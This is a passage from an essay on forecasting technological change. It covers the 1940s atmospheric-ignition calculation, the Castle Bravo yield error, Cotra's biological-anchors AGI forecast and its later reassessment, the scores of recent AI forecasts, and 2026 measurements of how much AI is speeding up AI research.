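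A mild pandemic did begin in 1977, caused by a different virus that closely resembled one from around 1950. A forecast that took its date from the ten-year cycle and its severity from 1918 would have been nearly right about the date but wrong about the severity.

### Two calculations about nuclear explosions

Nobody had set off a nuclear bomb before July 1945. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that one could heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would release more heat and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. No earlier explosion had come close to such temperatures, so physicists had no useful precedent and had to rely on a mechanistic argument. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this wouldn't happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later set out the reasoning in the Los Alamos report *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*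 (1946).

They compared the energy fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would radiate away. The reaction can sustain itself only if the gain exceeds the loss at some temperature. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate about as high as they thought physically possible. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, by about 60 percent in the worst case. Even so, they recommended further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

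The atmosphere survived that first test and some 500 later explosions above ground. This is weaker evidence that such calculations are reliable than it seems, because a failure would have left nobody to record it (an observation selection effect).

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands, American servicemen and a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23, one of whom died.

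The error came from the fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers knew this. They treated lithium-7, which made up most of the rest, as almost inert, but a fast enough neutron splits it into helium, tritium and another neutron. The extra tritium fused, and the extra neutrons split more of the bomb's uranium.

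The main precedent for the Bravo test was a single explosion, the 1952 Mike test, which yielded about 10 megatons. Mike's fuel was liquid deuterium, a form of hydrogen, and unlike Bravo's it contained no lithium. A model could therefore have reproduced Mike's yield exactly and still have mispredicted Bravo's. Similarly, a climate model can reproduce the Palaeocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum without including processes that matter only on a planet with ice sheets.

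The philosopher Toby Ord compares the two calculations in *The Precipice* (2020) and notes that the physicists got one right and the other wrong. He thinks this record was too poor to stake humanity's future on, though he doesn't conclude that the atmosphere had an even chance of igniting.

The calculations also had different goals. Konopinski and colleagues only had to show that the reaction could not sustain itself, so they could replace an unknown rate with the highest plausible one. The Bravo designers needed a best estimate of the yield, and any reaction they omitted would make that estimate wrong. Omitting a reaction can also make a worst-case bound fail, but the bound leaves some room for error. Such a bound is much more useful for deciding whether something can happen than for predicting how large it will be.

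### Brains and evolution as a yardstick for AI

Shulman and Bostrom had pointed out that if engineers tried to produce intelligence by rerunning evolution on computers, the forecast would depend on how much computing power that took. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used estimates of this kind to forecast when AGI would arrive. As Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains, GPT-3, then the most advanced AI system, had taken about 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. Cotra made several guesses, which she called anchors, about how many operations AGI would take. Some started from the computing capacity of a human brain. Another added up the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals that lived during our evolution, and nearly all of that computation took place in nematode worms.

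She averaged the anchors, weighting them by plausibility, and estimated when AI developers would have that much "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for how efficiently their algorithms use it. Her median date was 2053.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reassessed Cotra's forecast in 2026. AGI had not yet arrived, so he could check the forecast's inputs but not its conclusion. Cotra had in effect expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but according to the research group Epoch, it grew 10.7-fold a year. Her estimates of how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper were close. However, she expected better algorithms to make computing power about 1.3 times as productive each year, and the true figure was about 3.

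To see how much this matters, suppose that AGI requires 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3, roughly the distance Alexander mentions, and that growth stays constant from 2020:

| Assumption | Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figures | 1.3-fold | 3.6-fold | 2042 |
| The study she relied on, without her adjustment | 1.7-fold | 4.7-fold | 2038 |
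| Only the gain from algorithms corrected | 3-fold | 8.3-fold | 2033 |
| Everything corrected | 3-fold | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

Cotra's own median was later than 2042, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly over time. Correcting the estimate of the gain from algorithms accounts for nine of the ten years between the first row and the last. John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's 2023 model, an extension of Cotra's, and got 2030.

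The study in the second row found that matching a 2012 image classifier took 44 times less computation in 2019. Cotra thought researchers might improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on the abilities AGI would need, so she lowered the rate. Later research found that measured progress differs about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. The image test was easy and had little room left for improvement, so she should have raised the rate instead. She had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

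The biological anchors made surprisingly little difference to the forecast. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain planning over hours or days, hardly changes the result. Alexander isn't sure whether that was good method or luck. Nobody will know how much computation AGI takes until someone builds it, so the anchors remain untested.

Cotra's critics were right about different things. Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant, which Alexander doesn't think has happened. But Yudkowsky also had a good reason to expect AGI sooner, whether it came from existing methods or new ones. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. The blogger Nostalgebraist warned that the elaborate model depended on one or two weakly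 supported numbers, such as the rate of progress in algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for such inputs instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance of AGI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect.

### How recent AI forecasts have scored

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast extinction risk and also answered questions that would resolve within a few years. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. Across four such questions about AI, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

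Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over the following years. He compared forecasts by several groups, and his own, with 18 months of results:

| What they forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
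| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers surveyed in 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

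Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a sensible compromise after a single change of pace, but the new trend continued. He had also misread the test scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent takes as long as a rise from 10 to 20, so he should have expected later gains to be much bigger in percentage points.

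The misses are not independent, because the scores in mathematics and programming rose for largely the same reasons and most of the forecasters had doubted the same trend. So the table is much better evidence that forecasters missed this acceleration than that they generally underestimate technology.

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* did better with a different method. He wrote a story about each coming year, asking what developers would most naturally do next with the technology they had. Collier (2026) went through the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had foreseen that chatbots would earn enough to justify training runs costing over $100 million, that by 2025 developers would focus less on making models bigger and more on having them work longer on each answer, and that AI assistants would become useful in 2026.

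He was wrong about how institutions would use AI. He expected a flood of AI propaganda, and rival political groups retreating to separate versions of the internet. He also expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did. He told Collier he had been lucky to get some of the exact years right. A single successful story is weak evidence for his method, but his record suggests that reasoning about a technology's next step is easier than reasoning about how society will respond to it.

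How society responds matters most in forecasts of a transition, and the near-term scores hardly test it. Todd notes that most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. Someone could have predicted every test score correctly and still not know whether growth will accelerate or AI will escape human control.

Suppose we nevertheless used the Olympiad result to decide how much to trust each group's estimate of extinction risk. The experts had given that result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had. If we had started with even odds on which group had the better view of AI, we would now give the experts a 79 percent chance of having it. The weighted average of the median extinction estimates, 3 percent for the experts and 0.38 percent for the superforecasters, would rise from 1.7 to 2.4 percent. But this assumes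 that each group's view of AI produced both its Olympiad forecast and its extinction estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so even this small adjustment may be too large.

Better forecasters won't necessarily close this gap. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. He says researchers still need to learn how much their performance drops on less traditional questions, including how one event would change the chance of another.

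### Measuring the acceleration itself

Forecasters can now look directly at AI companies for signs that AI is speeding up its own development, so they no longer have to rely on inferences from the origin of culture or the industrial revolution.

One measure is the "time horizon", which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in 2025. It is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured in hours of work by a human expert. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon for software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought this forecast was too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). A new model had reached about 12 hours, less than three months after its predecessor had reached about five.

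The test also had too few hard tasks left, so METR could say only that the true figure was probably between 5.3 and 66 hours. That range runs from almost no improvement on the previous model to a 13-fold improvement. A test can therefore become least precise when progress is fastest. Harder tasks take time to write, and Cotra doubted that her colleagues could devise enough to keep up for the rest of the year.

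METR then tried to measure the pace of progress inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks there, studying data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half and, more tentatively, that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI assistance alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8).

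Doubling the rate of progress requires a much larger speed-up for human researchers. Suppose that better algorithms and bigger training runs had each contributed one unit of progress a year. To double the total to four without growing the training runs any faster, better algorithms have to contribute three units, three times as many as before. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the output without more experiments takes 3², or nine, times as much labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a range of four to nine for this step, then raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12-fold.

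These figures are much less certain than they look. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the pace may differ for messier work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the removed evidence could plausibly be read in several ways.

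The measurement still surprised people who follow the field closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If a forecaster expected 1.2 and was about as unsure of that as METR was of its estimate of 2, they should now move to about 1.5, near the geometric mean of the two. Prior expectations still matter after a measurement, though less than after a precedent from another subject.

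By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One new model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview reported by The News International in late November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

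Both companies may be right about themselves, since they use different measures and may have automated different parts of their research. Kavukcuoglu's remark is also compatible with a steady trend. If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without AI, and a company could need a lot of AI help just to maintain its usual pace. Conversely, a company's progress can accelerate for reasons unrelated to AI, which is why METR had to estimate AI's share separately. To learn the cause of a measured pace, we still need a mechanistic argument about what would have happened without AI.

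METR's estimate alone can't show how much the effect of AI varies between laboratories, just as a single transition can't show how much transitions vary. Google DeepMind's report suggests that the effect may vary a lot, so we shouldn't assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier in response to METR's findings. They all now think that AI that can replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Their new date depends on the acceleration continuing, and METR has so far observed only one change of pace.

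As with the industrial revolution, the same acceleration fits more than one description. The pace of progress may have doubled once and will now stay constant, or it may keep doubling, say every year. In the next year, Anthropic will make two years' worth of progress, measured at the old rate, if the pace stays constant, and about 2.9 years' worth if it keeps doubling. But a constant pace of three times the old rate, which is within METR's range, would produce 3 years' worth, so a year from now it could look the same as yearly doubling. After three years, that constant pace would have produced 9 years' worth of progress and yearly doubling about 20.
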